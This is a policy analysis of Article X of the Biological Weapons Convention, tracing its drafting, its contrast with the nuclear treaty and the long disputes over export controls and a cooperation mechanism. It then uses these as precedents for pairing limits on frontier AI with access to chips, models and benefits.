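# The Biological Weapons Convention's Article X as a Model for Sharing the Benefits of AI

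## What do the biological and nuclear weapons treaties promise in return for restraint?

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. By May 2025, 189 countries had joined (Lele 2025, *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*). A country that joins gives up for good any plan to turn anthrax into a weapon. In return, under Article X, the other parties undertake to make it easier for that country's laboratories to obtain the bacterial strains, fermenters and know-how needed to make an anthrax vaccine. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains a similar exchange, in which most parties give up nuclear weapons and all may share in civilian nuclear technology under Article IV.

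People who design international agreements on AI face a similar problem. They want states to accept limits on dangerous AI, and a state with little AI of its own will ask what it gets in return. Some proposals offer access to the technology. Most of these cite the nuclear treaty and few cite Article X, although biology is in one respect the closer parallel. Anyone with modest equipment can multiply a bacterial culture, much as anyone can copy a computer file, whereas a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh.

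Five terms recur in the AI proposals. AI benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to widen or speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, often measured in chip-hours or total operations. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Hosted access means using a model over the internet while its owner keeps the weights and can cut off the user.

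### Article X, clause by clause

Article X is two paragraphs long. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* reprints the full treaty with a short history of its negotiation. In the opening clause of Article X, the parties undertake to "facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials, and scientific and technical knowledge for peaceful work with biological agents and toxins. Facilitating exchange requires less than supplying these things, because a government can do it without paying for anything, for example by speeding up a licence or letting its scientists publish and travel. The clause also sets no amount, deadline or price.

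The same sentence gives every party "the right to participate in" the exchange, but not a claim to any particular machine or strain. If a supplier turns a state away, the state can ask for consultations under Article V or complain of a breach to the UN Security Council under Article VI, but the treaty creates no tribunal to rule on the refusal.

Under Article X, parties "in a position to do so" *shall* also cooperate in developing and applying biological discoveries to prevent disease or for other peaceful purposes, whether alone or with other states or international organisations. This is the closest Article X comes to an obligation to help. But the treaty does not appoint anyone to decide which parties are in such a position, so each government decides for itself.

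The second paragraph requires parties to carry out the whole treaty in a manner "designed to avoid hampering" one another's economic or technological development, or international cooperation in peaceful biology. The word "designed" makes this a weaker test than it may look, because it applies to how governments draw up their rules, not to the results. Richard Lennane, who once headed the treaty's small support unit, makes this point in an essay cited in *Options for International Cooperation under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill and Garzón Maceda, 2022), published for the UN's disarmament research institute. He argues that every government could design its rules in good faith and laboratories in poorer countries would still struggle to buy what they need.

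Article III limits what parties may share. They may not transfer biological weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly, and may not "assist, encourage, or induce" any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them. Article I defines these weapons by purpose rather than by a list of forbidden germs, banning agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Selling a fermenter to a vaccine plant is therefore the sort of trade that Article X encourages, while selling the same fermenter to a plant that secretly grows anthrax for bombs would breach Article III. Biologists and diplomats call such goods dual-use because they have both peaceful and harmful uses. The treaty does not say who should guess what a buyer intends, so exporting governments do it themselves, which led to later quarrels over export controls.

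### How the clauses got there

Article X came late to the negotiations. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons alone in 1969, but its drafts from that year and the next contained nothing like Article X, according to the United Kingdom's *What constitutes assistance and cooperation under Article X?* (2021), a working paper that reconstructs the drafting from conference records and Foreign Office files. The Soviet Union and its allies, like the non-aligned states, wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together. On 30 March 1971 the Soviet bloc changed position and tabled a draft covering only biological weapons. Its Article X already included the duty to facilitate exchange, the right to take part and the rule against hampering.

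Much of the language came from the nuclear treaty, then three years old. The United Kingdom traces the opening clause to that treaty's Article IV. A comparison with *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the text published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), shows that the rule against hampering follows Article III, paragraph 3. That paragraph governs how states run *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material stays in civilian use, so in the nuclear treaty the phrase restrains inspectors. The biological treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet drafters applied the phrase to everything done under the treaty, which made the rule much wider and much vaguer.

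In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. The American copy, in the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971), keeps the Soviet wording on exchange and hampering but contains no duty to contribute to research. Eleven neutral and non-aligned states, among them Brazil, India, Nigeria, Sweden and Yugoslavia, proposed that duty twelve days later. American diplomats thought the addition should follow the nuclear treaty more closely. The Foreign Office called it "a harmless addition" in an internal note and suggested inserting "in a position to do so", because some likely parties had so little science. The final draft of 28 September included both the duty and the qualification.

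The eleven states also proposed a preamble paragraph on the savings from disarmament. Yugoslavia wanted the treaty to reflect the idea that these savings should go to social and economic development, chiefly in developing countries. Both requests appear in the annual report of the negotiating body, the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1971), but the signed preamble has no such paragraph. Nobody seems to have fought over Article X itself. The UN General Assembly commended the treaty by 110 votes to none. France abstained because it feared for the older ban on using chemical weapons and thought the controls inadequate, and China, which had taken no part in the talks, attacked the treaty for leaving out chemical weapons. Neither complained about cooperation. That is some evidence of consent, though the word "harmless" suggests that at least one consenting government did not expect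 the clause to require much of it.

### Where the nuclear exchange differs

The biological treaty places the same obligations on every party. Each undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop or keep biological weapons, and any party that had stocks when the treaty took effect had nine months to destroy them or divert them to peaceful use. Under the nuclear treaty, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but promise not to pass them on. All other parties renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Because these non-nuclear states carry most of the burden, the treaty offers them technology under Article IV and, in Article VI, a pledge by all parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

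A state without nuclear weapons that joins the nuclear treaty accepts a permanent inequality, and civilian technology is part of the compensation. The biological treaty imposes no such inequality, and a state that joins it benefits before any equipment changes hands because its stronger neighbours have renounced the same weapons. The United States had already renounced biological warfare unilaterally in November 1969, with nothing in exchange. An AI agreement under which a few states kept frontier AI while the rest accepted limits would be more like the nuclear case, and the states accepting limits would presumably press harder for compensation.

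The two treaties have almost the same wording on who supplies the benefit. Both place the duty to contribute on parties "in a position to do so", and neither specifies an amount. The differences favour recipients under the nuclear treaty. Its Article IV refers to an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", provided that a state keeps its promises about weapons. It also directs cooperation "especially" to the territories of states without nuclear weapons, with "due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world". Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention includes no inalienable right and doesn't mention developing countries.

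Article V of the nuclear treaty is the only place in either treaty where the drafters wrote down terms of supply. It offers non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which were then thought useful for digging canals and harbours. The charge is to be "as low as possible" and exclude research and development costs, and the article calls for an international body to handle the service. Interest in such explosions later faded, and the article lost its relevance.

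The widest gap is institutional. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, carries out the nuclear treaty's inspections and also runs a technical cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and expert advice for uses such as cancer treatment, farming and power generation. Article IV does not mention the Agency by name, and the programme serves the Agency's members whether or not they have joined the treaty. Still, a government that wants nuclear help knows where to apply. (Whether such help has encouraged weapons programmes or prevented them is a separate dispute.)

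The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent body. Its support unit had three people when Revill and Garzón Maceda wrote in 2022. Later that year the parties added one post whose work includes cooperation, according to CBW Events' *International cooperation and assistance at WG6* (2025), a briefing by the analyst Richard Guthrie. In August 2025 they were still negotiating over a cooperation mechanism to help carry out Article X. Much of the practical work is done through the World Health Organization and its counterparts for food and animal health, or directly between governments.

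The Biological Weapons Convention's lack of an inspectorate matters as much as its lack of an aid programme. Under Article III of the nuclear treaty, suppliers may send nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state only if safeguards will cover the material involved, and an outside body checks that this condition is met. Suppliers of biological equipment have no comparable condition to apply, so buyers cannot obtain a certificate showing that they meet it.

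### Two readings of the same article

Many delegations from developing countries, especially in the Non-Aligned Movement, the bloc through which most of them negotiate, regard cooperation as half of a "grand bargain" in which they renounced biological weapons and are owed access to biology in exchange. They can point to the words "shall" and "right" in the text, and to the amendment of August 1971, which added a duty to contribute where the text had dealt only with exchange and hampering. They can also cite the American ambassador at the time, who called Article X "an important corollary" to giving up the weapons and thought that perhaps no other article better expressed the aim of the talks. Later practice also supports their view. The parties jointly welcomed work on an international vaccine programme in 1991 and encouraged support for global disease monitoring in 1996, both of which go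 well beyond not hindering science.

The other view, more common among Western and richer states, is that the treaty exists for security and that Article X mainly stops it from obstructing legitimate research. Amanda Moodie, an American specialist who has served on her country's delegation, says in Revill and Garzón Maceda that the convention is "ultimately a disarmament treaty, not a development-assistance tool". The Soviet ambassador who introduced the article justified it by saying that a ban on weapons "must not adversely affect" peaceful biology. The missing paragraph on disarmament savings also supports this view, as does the treaty's structure, since the ban holds "in any circumstances" and no clause releases a party because others have shared too little.

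The bargain also gained some of its importance later. Gunnar Jeremias, a German researcher writing in the same collection, finds that cooperation caused little controversy in 1971. He links the growing interest in it to outside developments, including developing countries' campaign for a new international economic order and the habit of thinking about the biological treaty in terms of the nuclear one.

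Neither reading explains all of Article X. The security reading fits the second paragraph well but cannot account for the duty to cooperate in the first, and Moodie accepts that states may not ignore this obligation. The bargain reading explains that duty, but it is hard to determine from it how much cooperation any given state owes. Guthrie, who describes Article X as a "key bargain", states its core cautiously: states renounce biological weapons and accept controls, and in return peaceful biology is not hindered. The exchange of equipment and knowledge is a further undertaking.

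The United Kingdom opposes defining which activities count under Article X. It argues that a list would probably be too short, and that help governments give outside the treaty's own channels should also count. This broad scope is convenient for donors. If a laboratory safety course, a disease-surveillance grant and a joint research project all count, and no one has fixed how much is enough, a donor can always report that it complies. A country still waiting for equipment it requested has no agreed standard for showing otherwise.

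## Why have developing countries disputed Article X for decades?

For about ten years after the treaty took effect, Article X drew little attention. That changed in 1986 at the second of the review conferences, which the parties hold roughly every five years. The final documents of that conference and most later ones listed steps governments should take under the article: train foreign scientists, improve disease surveillance, share more information and help expand vaccine production. Because the conferences decide by consensus, rich countries had agreed to these lists too, so developing countries could treat them as more than aspirations.

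As the Non-Aligned Movement gained influence in the talks, its members shifted the emphasis from not hampering development to assisting it. Poorer states often ask for biotechnology and the equipment to use it, hoping to narrow the gap with rich countries and depend less on their aid.

### The protocol talks

In the 1990s the parties set out to add inspections to the treaty. Government experts reported in September 1993 on 21 possible ways of checking compliance, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). A special conference the next year created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol. Cooperation was one of the four main topics in the group's mandate. This gave developing countries leverage, because states that wanted inspections now had to agree on Article X as well.

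The Non-Aligned Movement asked for a Cooperation Committee to monitor and review how parties carried out Article X. The proposal met resistance because the committee might have prescribed new measures and judged whether parties were meeting their obligations. Until then, each government had judged its own compliance.

Export controls caused even more anger, mainly at the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting states, formed in 1985, that agrees common lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment. Each member then requires a licence under its own law to export a listed item. Critics saw the group as a closed club whose rules fell hardest on developing countries and on states outside Western alliances. They also argued that sellers would not need to check buyers if inspectors under the planned protocol were already checking that every party used biology peacefully. In 1994 China and several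 other states called for an end to all restrictions on transfers between parties. Exporting states replied that Article III, which forbids helping anyone to acquire biological weapons, makes each government responsible for its own exports.

Another proposal would have kept the licences but let a body attached to the protocol rule on refusals, so that a laboratory denied a fermenter could appeal. One side wanted an international body to make the decision, while the other insisted on leaving it to individual states. Jenni Rissanen, who reported on the talks in February 2001, called these positions "apparently irreconcilable" in a passage quoted by Revill and Garzón Maceda. Lennane, who took part in the negotiations as an Australian diplomat, writes in the same collection that Western governments interpret any call for a cooperation committee as a plan for a tribunal that could overturn their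 refusal to supply a "rogue state".

In May 2001 seven countries, including China, Cuba, Iran and Pakistan, were still asking to resume work on the unsettled points in the running draft. On 25 July the United States rejected the protocol, mainly because it thought the inspections would fail to catch violators and expose military and commercial secrets, and the talks stopped. Article X was therefore not the main cause of the collapse, although the dispute over export controls may well have slowed the rest of the negotiations. Developing countries lost the Cooperation Committee along with the inspections.

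### A database with few matches

The parties went back to annual meetings, with Article X regularly on the agenda. In 2011 they agreed on two modest tools: a database where governments could request or offer help, and a series of national reports on what each party had done under Article X. The timetable for the reports was unclear because the English text asked for them "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates discovered in August 2026 that the other five language versions all said every two years.

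A team at Johns Hopkins University later asked people who work on the treaty how these tools had fared. Between June 2024 and January 2025, it held 35 interviews with 48 experts from 26 countries. Of the experts, 29 worked on or with national delegations, nine came from international organisations and ten were independent. The team sent nearly 150 invitations to 84 delegations, and most never answered. This left a serious gap in the sample, because several of the governments that care most about export controls and sanctions did not take part. For those governments, the researchers relied on published statements. The interviews show the range of opinion but not how common any opinion is among the parties.

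The database held 76 requests and 30 offers, but none of the interviewees could name a partnership that had come out of it. Several people with experience on donor delegations knew of no reply to any offer posted there. Governments asking for help mostly want materials, technology and stronger laboratories, while donors mostly offer advice on preventing proliferation and on writing the treaty into national law, so more offers of the same sort would not close the gap.

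Some governments hesitate to post a request in the database because it reveals a weakness to every other party, and some do not know precisely what to ask for. Instead, they often approach the treaty's support unit, which finds a suitable donor and introduces the two sides. This has reportedly produced partnerships, but they rarely appear in the database, so cooperation may be taking place even where it shows none.

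The national reports have a similar weakness. The team counted 39 of them, from 12 states, the European Union and one multinational partnership against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Many interviewees rarely or never read them. One expert suggested that some diplomats in Geneva do not know about technical projects in their own countries, and so keep saying that Article X is not working.

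### Sanctions, licences and orders nobody places

The sharpest accusation comes from Cuba, Iran and Venezuela, which say that what they call unilateral coercive measures keep out medical and laboratory supplies, damage public health and so violate Article X. By this they mean sanctions and embargoes imposed without UN authority, above all by the United States. They and other importing states make much the same complaint about refused export licences.

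The rule against hampering development is an awkward basis for the complaint about sanctions, because it governs how parties carry out the convention, and an embargo on Cuba or Iran usually has other purposes. The duty to facilitate exchange fits the complaint better, but Article X doesn't define how far that duty must override a government's foreign policy.

Exporting states deny that they block legitimate trade. They cite their duty under Article III and the large amount of aid they give. Britain and the United States report that few of their biological exports need a licence and that they refuse very few applications. Several interviewees added that sanctions usually exempt health and humanitarian goods, and some called the claims of widespread refusals exaggerated.

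The low refusal figures are probably accurate, but they count only applications that suppliers submit. Lennane, in Revill and Garzón Maceda, describes how a sale can fail without a refusal. A clinic in a poor country orders a small quantity of a diagnostic reagent. The supplier would almost certainly get a licence, but the paperwork would cost more than the sale is worth, so it turns the order down. Another supplier is unsure it would get approval and doesn't apply. A third gets a licence, but the freight company won't carry the package, which is more likely when the company makes little money on the destination. The clinic doesn't get the reagent in any of these cases, although no official has refused a licence.

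Sanctions can have the same effect on a larger scale. A company may refuse even plainly legal sales to a sanctioned country because it fears upsetting a government whose market matters more to it. Its own government cannot force it to sell. One independent expert told the Johns Hopkins team about serious difficulty obtaining supplies for medical research, including vaccine development. Even if a large exporter refuses only a small share of requests, those refusals may cover much of what one laboratory needed that year.

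Lennane explains persuasively how trade gets lost, but nobody has measured how many orders disappear in this way. He wants the parties to set up a group to collect the numbers and suggest remedies, and to bar it from examining individual licence decisions or bilateral disputes. He thinks that the most vocal countries on both sides have quarrels of their own, and that most developing countries have a more ordinary problem with supply.

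Not all developing countries oppose export controls. Most of the interviewees supported them, whatever their region or income group. Several, including some from non-aligned states, said that controls help trade because a licence reassures everyone that the buyer handles dangerous material safely. One saw the Australia Group's rules as the world's working standard, which at least lets buyers know in advance what sellers will expect. The most determined critics are largely missing from this sample, so the finding shows only that the Non-Aligned Movement is divided.

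A more specific grievance is that the Australia Group does not publish the reasons for refusals, so a rejected buyer can neither contest the decision nor fix whatever worried the seller. One non-aligned delegation said that export controls need not impede legitimate work if they are run properly, but that they are easy to abuse. Some delegations still want the convention to have its own export control system, with a body to hear disputes. Opponents argue, as they did in the 1990s, that deciding by consensus would weaken the controls and that an outside body would intrude on national sovereignty. Revill and Garzón Maceda suggest raising particular complaints through the consultations that Article V already allows, though they doubt that this would satisfy everyone.

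### The cooperation mechanism

The parties tried again at the ninth review conference in 2022. CBW Events reports that agreement on some kind of mechanism for Article X was key to reaching consensus there. The conference decided only to develop a mechanism "with a view to establishing" it, and left the details to a new Working Group, which had 60 days of substantive meetings between 2023 and 2026.

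Iran and the Non-Aligned Movement revived the idea of a Cooperation Committee. Most other proposals were for a body that would help governments cooperate without judging their compliance or ruling on refused licences. Canada and the Philippines combined the proposals into one design, in which a Steering Group of up to 20 states would manage projects and a trust fund. An Advisory Group open to all parties would oversee this work and hear concerns about Article X. Review conferences would still have the final say. The Non-Aligned Movement would get a permanent forum for its complaints, but not the powers it had sought in the 1990s.

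The parties found funding harder to settle. The fund could draw on assessed contributions, which are compulsory dues, or on voluntary ones. In August 2025, supporters of dues argued that they would make every party feel it owned the mechanism, while opponents said developing countries would be paying for their own assistance. Voluntary contributions are more flexible but can vary from year to year. Pakistan suggested a compromise of "voluntary but assessed" contributions, in effect a published target for each country, but others feared governments would treat the target as a ceiling. Some donors also wanted recipients to pay part of the cost of each project so that they would keep it going afterwards. Many delegations thought even a small charge would deter poorer states.

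The draft moved towards the donors' position. India pointed out in August 2026 that discussion of the fund had begun with assessed contributions (dues) and that delegations had switched to voluntary ones in search of consensus. Developing countries have long complained that donors decide for themselves what to give, and a voluntary fund leaves that unchanged unless governments choose to put more money through it. The Johns Hopkins team proposes combining the two. Assessed contributions would pay for a short list of activities that all parties accept as central to the treaty, such as preparing for a deliberate attack, and voluntary contributions would pay for broader work on public health.

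Donors also wanted influence. In February 2026 delegates discussed giving observer rights in the Steering Group to any party that contributed more than 10 per cent of the fund's annual target, with a threshold of 20 per cent for outside bodies, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Some thought this gave funders too much say, while others expected funders to stay away without it.

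### How cooperation and security became one package

The same conference in 2022 also decided to develop a second mechanism to review new science and advise the parties on it. States worried about weapons tend to value this scientific review for its warnings of new threats, while many developing countries care more about the cooperation mechanism. Neither mechanism depends much on the other technically, but CBW Events notes that delegations have linked them so closely over the years that neither is likely to pass alone. Drafters have even reordered paragraphs so that the two texts match.

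The link can help, since each side has something to gain from the other's project. But under the consensus rule, a single country's objection to one project can stop both. During 2024 the Working Group's chair, from Brazil, proposed a special conference in 2025 to adopt the two mechanisms early, and the idea had wide support. Near the end of the December session, Russia put forward its own interpretation of the group's mandate, and the plan stopped abruptly. Thirty-nine states, most of them European, submitted a paper with the opposite interpretation, but it did not restore consensus. Because of this procedural dispute, developing countries lost their best chance of an early cooperation mechanism.

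The aid itself can also raise suspicions about weapons. In 2022 Russia alleged that US-supported public health laboratories in Ukraine were violating the treaty, and it took the matter to the UN Security Council. Ukraine and the United States denied the allegation, and several other governments called such partnerships prime examples of cooperation under Article X. Governments that expect such accusations may become more reluctant to fund or host a laboratory.

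The dispute over Article X also extends to verification. In February 2026 the United States proposed that future talks on verification concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them. Many delegations resisted, and some wanted checks on "all provisions of the Convention", a phrase they use to include Article X. Inspectors would then have to assess aid as well as weapons, although the parties have never agreed how much aid is enough.

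By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had formally or informally agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, up from 75 per cent in February. That figure overstates how close they were, because agreement on any passage lapses if the whole text fails. Informal agreement was also open to revision. On the first day, delegations reopened several paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks, and the chair reminded them that "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody".

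Some of the oldest disputes remained unresolved. India and Norway led small-group talks on sanctions towards what one facilitator called "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". Delegates agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers after rewriting it to recall what earlier review conferences had said, but they left part of it open. The United States objected to letting the trust fund accept money from donors that are not parties to the treaty, such as the European Union. Every other delegation that spoke on the point wanted to allow these donors, and the Netherlands warned that it would probably give nothing if the EU could not contribute.

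Failure might harm developing countries more than others. CBW Events reports that by August 2026 individual delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might do more to control biological weapons. Guthrie, who writes its reports, considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons, an obvious choice. That protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so states could use it to pursue scientific advice and investigations of suspected attacks without offering anything on cooperation.

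The Working Group opened its tenth and last scheduled session on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The outcome was still open, and any recommendations would go to the next review conference, due in 2027.

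## How would an AI agreement pair restrictions with access?

Article X does not specify what any party must supply, and this has caused much of the dispute over it. The drafters of an AI agreement would have to decide early which parts of AI one country can share with another. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort these into three categories: the resources used to develop AI, access to finished AI systems, and the money AI earns. They take their precedents mainly from nuclear, health and climate programmes, so the parallels with Article X below are this report's addition.

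### What a country could share

Development resources include compute, skilled people, data and information about how to train models. They come closest to the "fullest possible exchange" in the opening clause of Article X. Only a few companies and governments control them. Dennis and colleagues point out that single companies dominate some steps in making AI chips, as ASML does in lithography machines and NVIDIA does in chip design, and governments can refuse export licences for the products.

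How easily a supplier can take back a resource depends on its form. A cloud company can end a customer's access to rented compute at any time, because the chips never leave its data centre. Chips in the recipient's building are much harder to recover, and a supplier cannot take back a published training method or an engineer's education. Engineers may still leave the recipient country, however. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

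The company that owns a model usually decides who gets access to the finished system, within limits set by its government. A company keeps control if it offers only hosted access, but it cannot take back published weights. Giving access to finished systems resembles the duty in Article X to cooperate in applying discoveries for peaceful purposes, since the recipient can use an invention without getting the means to make it. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Iran or Venezuela, two of the countries that invoke Article X to complain about sanctions. Price can also exclude people. A year of ChatGPT's $20 monthly subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries.

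Financial proceeds would come from company profits or from taxes on them. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would pledge in advance a share of any profits above a very high threshold. A payer can stop future payments but can't recover money the recipient has already spent. No wording in Article X covers this kind of sharing. The closest precedent in its history is the abandoned preamble paragraph on savings from disarmament. The record of foreign aid gives little reason to expect much from a voluntary promise. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN target of 0.7 per cent of national income.

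Across all three categories, the benefits that a supplier can most easily withdraw tend to leave the recipient most dependent. A supplier who wants lasting influence over the recipient's conduct would offer hosted access, while a recipient who wants to build its own industry would ask for chips and training. The Biological Weapons Convention's database of requests and offers shows a similar mismatch.

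### What the proposals promise

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems that take more than a set amount of compute to train. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI, produced a longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It sets out rules to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Neither text is under negotiation.

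Two other proposals describe an exchange without drafting a treaty. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies use their lead in AI for global security and prosperity. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford paper, combines benefits for poorer countries with controls on dangerous capabilities.

| Proposal | What it restricts | What it gives | Who gives it | On what condition |
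|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | AI systems above 10²⁴ training operations; regulation from 10²¹ | Future measures to spread benefits worldwide | All parties jointly | None stated |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed from 10²²; some AI research | Permission to buy and run AI chips | Chip sellers, under a joint authority | Membership and monitoring |
| O'Keefe | Spread of high-risk frontier models to non-members | Peaceful uses of AI | The United States and its allies | Safe development and non-proliferation |
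| Adan and colleagues | Spread of dangerous capabilities | Money, technology and training | Depends on the mechanism | "Conditions of safety" |

The benefits clause in Miotti's draft, Article VII, is a single sentence in which each party "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. This promise to work out an arrangement later is closer to the nuclear treaty's pledge to negotiate on disarmament than to that treaty's Article IV, and it is weaker than Article X, whose duties already bind the parties. The word "globally" also removes any reward for joining, since a country outside the treaty would benefit as much as one inside. The draft provides for negotiations on an international agency, but that agency would enforce the limits, adjust them and do research, with no task of helping poorer members.

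The ban in the same draft leaves less to share than it may seem, because it covers possessing, transferring and using models above the training cap as well as developing them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. That is about four times the cap, so a party could not run the model or pass it on.

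Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, and their terms of trade are far more exact. Under Article VI of their draft, sales of AI chips between parties have "a presumption of approval" and sales to outsiders "a presumption of denial". The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter. Even a party could buy them only if the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, agreed by consensus. This is because chips last only a few years, but a country with its own factory could leave the agreement and keep making them.

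An ordinary member of the agreement could buy chips, run today's AI services and pursue specialised work such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. A country that stayed out would lose its supply of chips. It could still rent compute or use models over the internet, though the authors suggest that the coalition could block that access too. They describe continued access to chips as a positive incentive to join.

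The draft does not oblige anyone to sell chips, lower the price or pay for a poor member's data centre. Compared with Article X, it does much to facilitate exchange but has no equivalent of the duty on parties "in a position to do so" to contribute. The member's access would also depend on decisions it had no vote on. The Executive Council could cap the world's yearly chip production, and the coalition's technical body would have to approve each transfer. Monitoring might include equipment that let the council switch off chips remotely if inspectors could not verify how a country was using them.

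In return, the draft offers suppliers an outside check on the buyer, which exporters of biological equipment have never had. Inspectors would watch any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's advanced H100 chips. This monitoring, which the paper compares with nuclear safeguards, would let a seller approve an order without having to trust the buyer's word.

The Scher draft would restrict the sharing of knowledge more than the sharing of equipment. Parties could not share prohibited research on training methods or chip design, even by teaching or publishing it. The draft would therefore apply a prohibition like the one in Article III of the biological treaty to much ordinary research on general-purpose AI, whereas Article X favours the exchange of ordinary research.

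O'Keefe models his proposal on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States offered to promote peaceful nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Dennis and colleagues summarise the idea as an alliance of countries committed to developing AI safely and keeping high-risk frontier models from non-members. This comes close to exchanging restraint for access. But an alliance led by the United States and its democratic partners would also select members by political alignment, whereas any country may join the Biological Weapons Convention.

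The Oxford framework by Adan and colleagues makes the broadest offer, combining redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The last two correspond roughly to Articles X and III of the Biological Weapons Convention, while redistribution is the sort of demand that negotiators left out in 1971. The framework also considers what countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America would need in place before they could use the help. It defines benefit sharing as fair access "under conditions of safety", which negotiators would still need to turn into obligations. They would have to specify whether the condition applies to the technology, the recipient's laboratories or the recipient's whole AI policy.

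Trade offers another way to reward members. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and finds three main incentives beyond safety itself: a joint research project, shared AI resources, and access to markets. In the market version, proposed by the researcher Robert Trager and colleagues, an international body would certify countries that meet its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Nobody would have to decide which governments can afford to help or how much they owe, which has been a persistent difficulty with Article X. However, market access would do little for a country too poor to buy AI products.

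Writers looking for precedents usually choose institutions with money and staff. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) includes the Biological Weapons Convention among its five case studies for AI governance, but the lesson it draws is about verification. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees, and the treaty had no means of detecting it. For benefit sharing, the paper uses the International Atomic Energy Agency and the chemical weapons agency, which supports peaceful chemistry. It does not discuss Article X in its account of the biological treaty. That omission is understandable if the aim is to find a working aid programme, but a draft like Miotti's, which promises benefits with no body to deliver them, has more in common with Article X than with either agency.

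### What governments offer now

American chip policy shows how access can come with conditions without being a bargain over AI safety. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and capped chip shipments to some of them. A commentary from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describes the rule's purpose as blocking China's access to advanced chips and reports complaints that it would shut American companies out of important markets. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

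Two Washington think tanks soon advised on what should follow. Carnegie Endowment (2025) favoured keeping some system of tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland and more action against smuggling to China. It also recommended using chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025) advised the US government to continue developing data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the United States in compute. It also suggested helping other countries use AI applications, partly so that fewer would want their own frontier-scale compute.

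That last suggestion is somewhat like an exchange, since a country would get to use AI and have less reason to build its own. But the country would promise nothing, and the stated aim is to make the United States "the AI partner of choice". The Gulf safeguards are closer to a restriction in return for access, but they are meant to preserve an American lead, and the United States would accept no matching limit.

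Other American offers are commercial. The Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, authorised nearly $8 million for AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the government to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. An earlier partnership led by the State Department was closer to ordinary aid. It pledged $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries.

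China presents its offers as development cooperation. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative names shared benefits as a basic principle and includes support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries. In July 2025 it published an action plan and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a forum based in China, lists these steps and criticises export controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset". China has also objected to undue export restrictions on developing countries through the UN General Assembly resolutions it has sponsored on peaceful uses of technology. China and others made much the same argument about the Australia Group in the 1990s.

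China may still expect political support in return for its cooperation. Dennis and colleagues note that both China and the United States could use shared technology to win support for their own approaches to AI governance. Even without signing a formal condition, a government might understand that its votes and purchases affect what it receives.

The UN supports AI capacity-building without asking states for restraint. The General Assembly has adopted a resolution on international cooperation in building AI capacity and has set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Secretary-General has published a report on ways to fund capacity-building, titled "Innovative voluntary financing options". Delegates discussing a trust fund for Article X also ended up with voluntary funding.

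The American offers depend mostly on purchases, security or political alignment, the Chinese offers may depend on political alignment, and the UN programmes are open to countries that have made no promise about dangerous AI. None of them rewards a country for limiting its own training runs.

### A worked example

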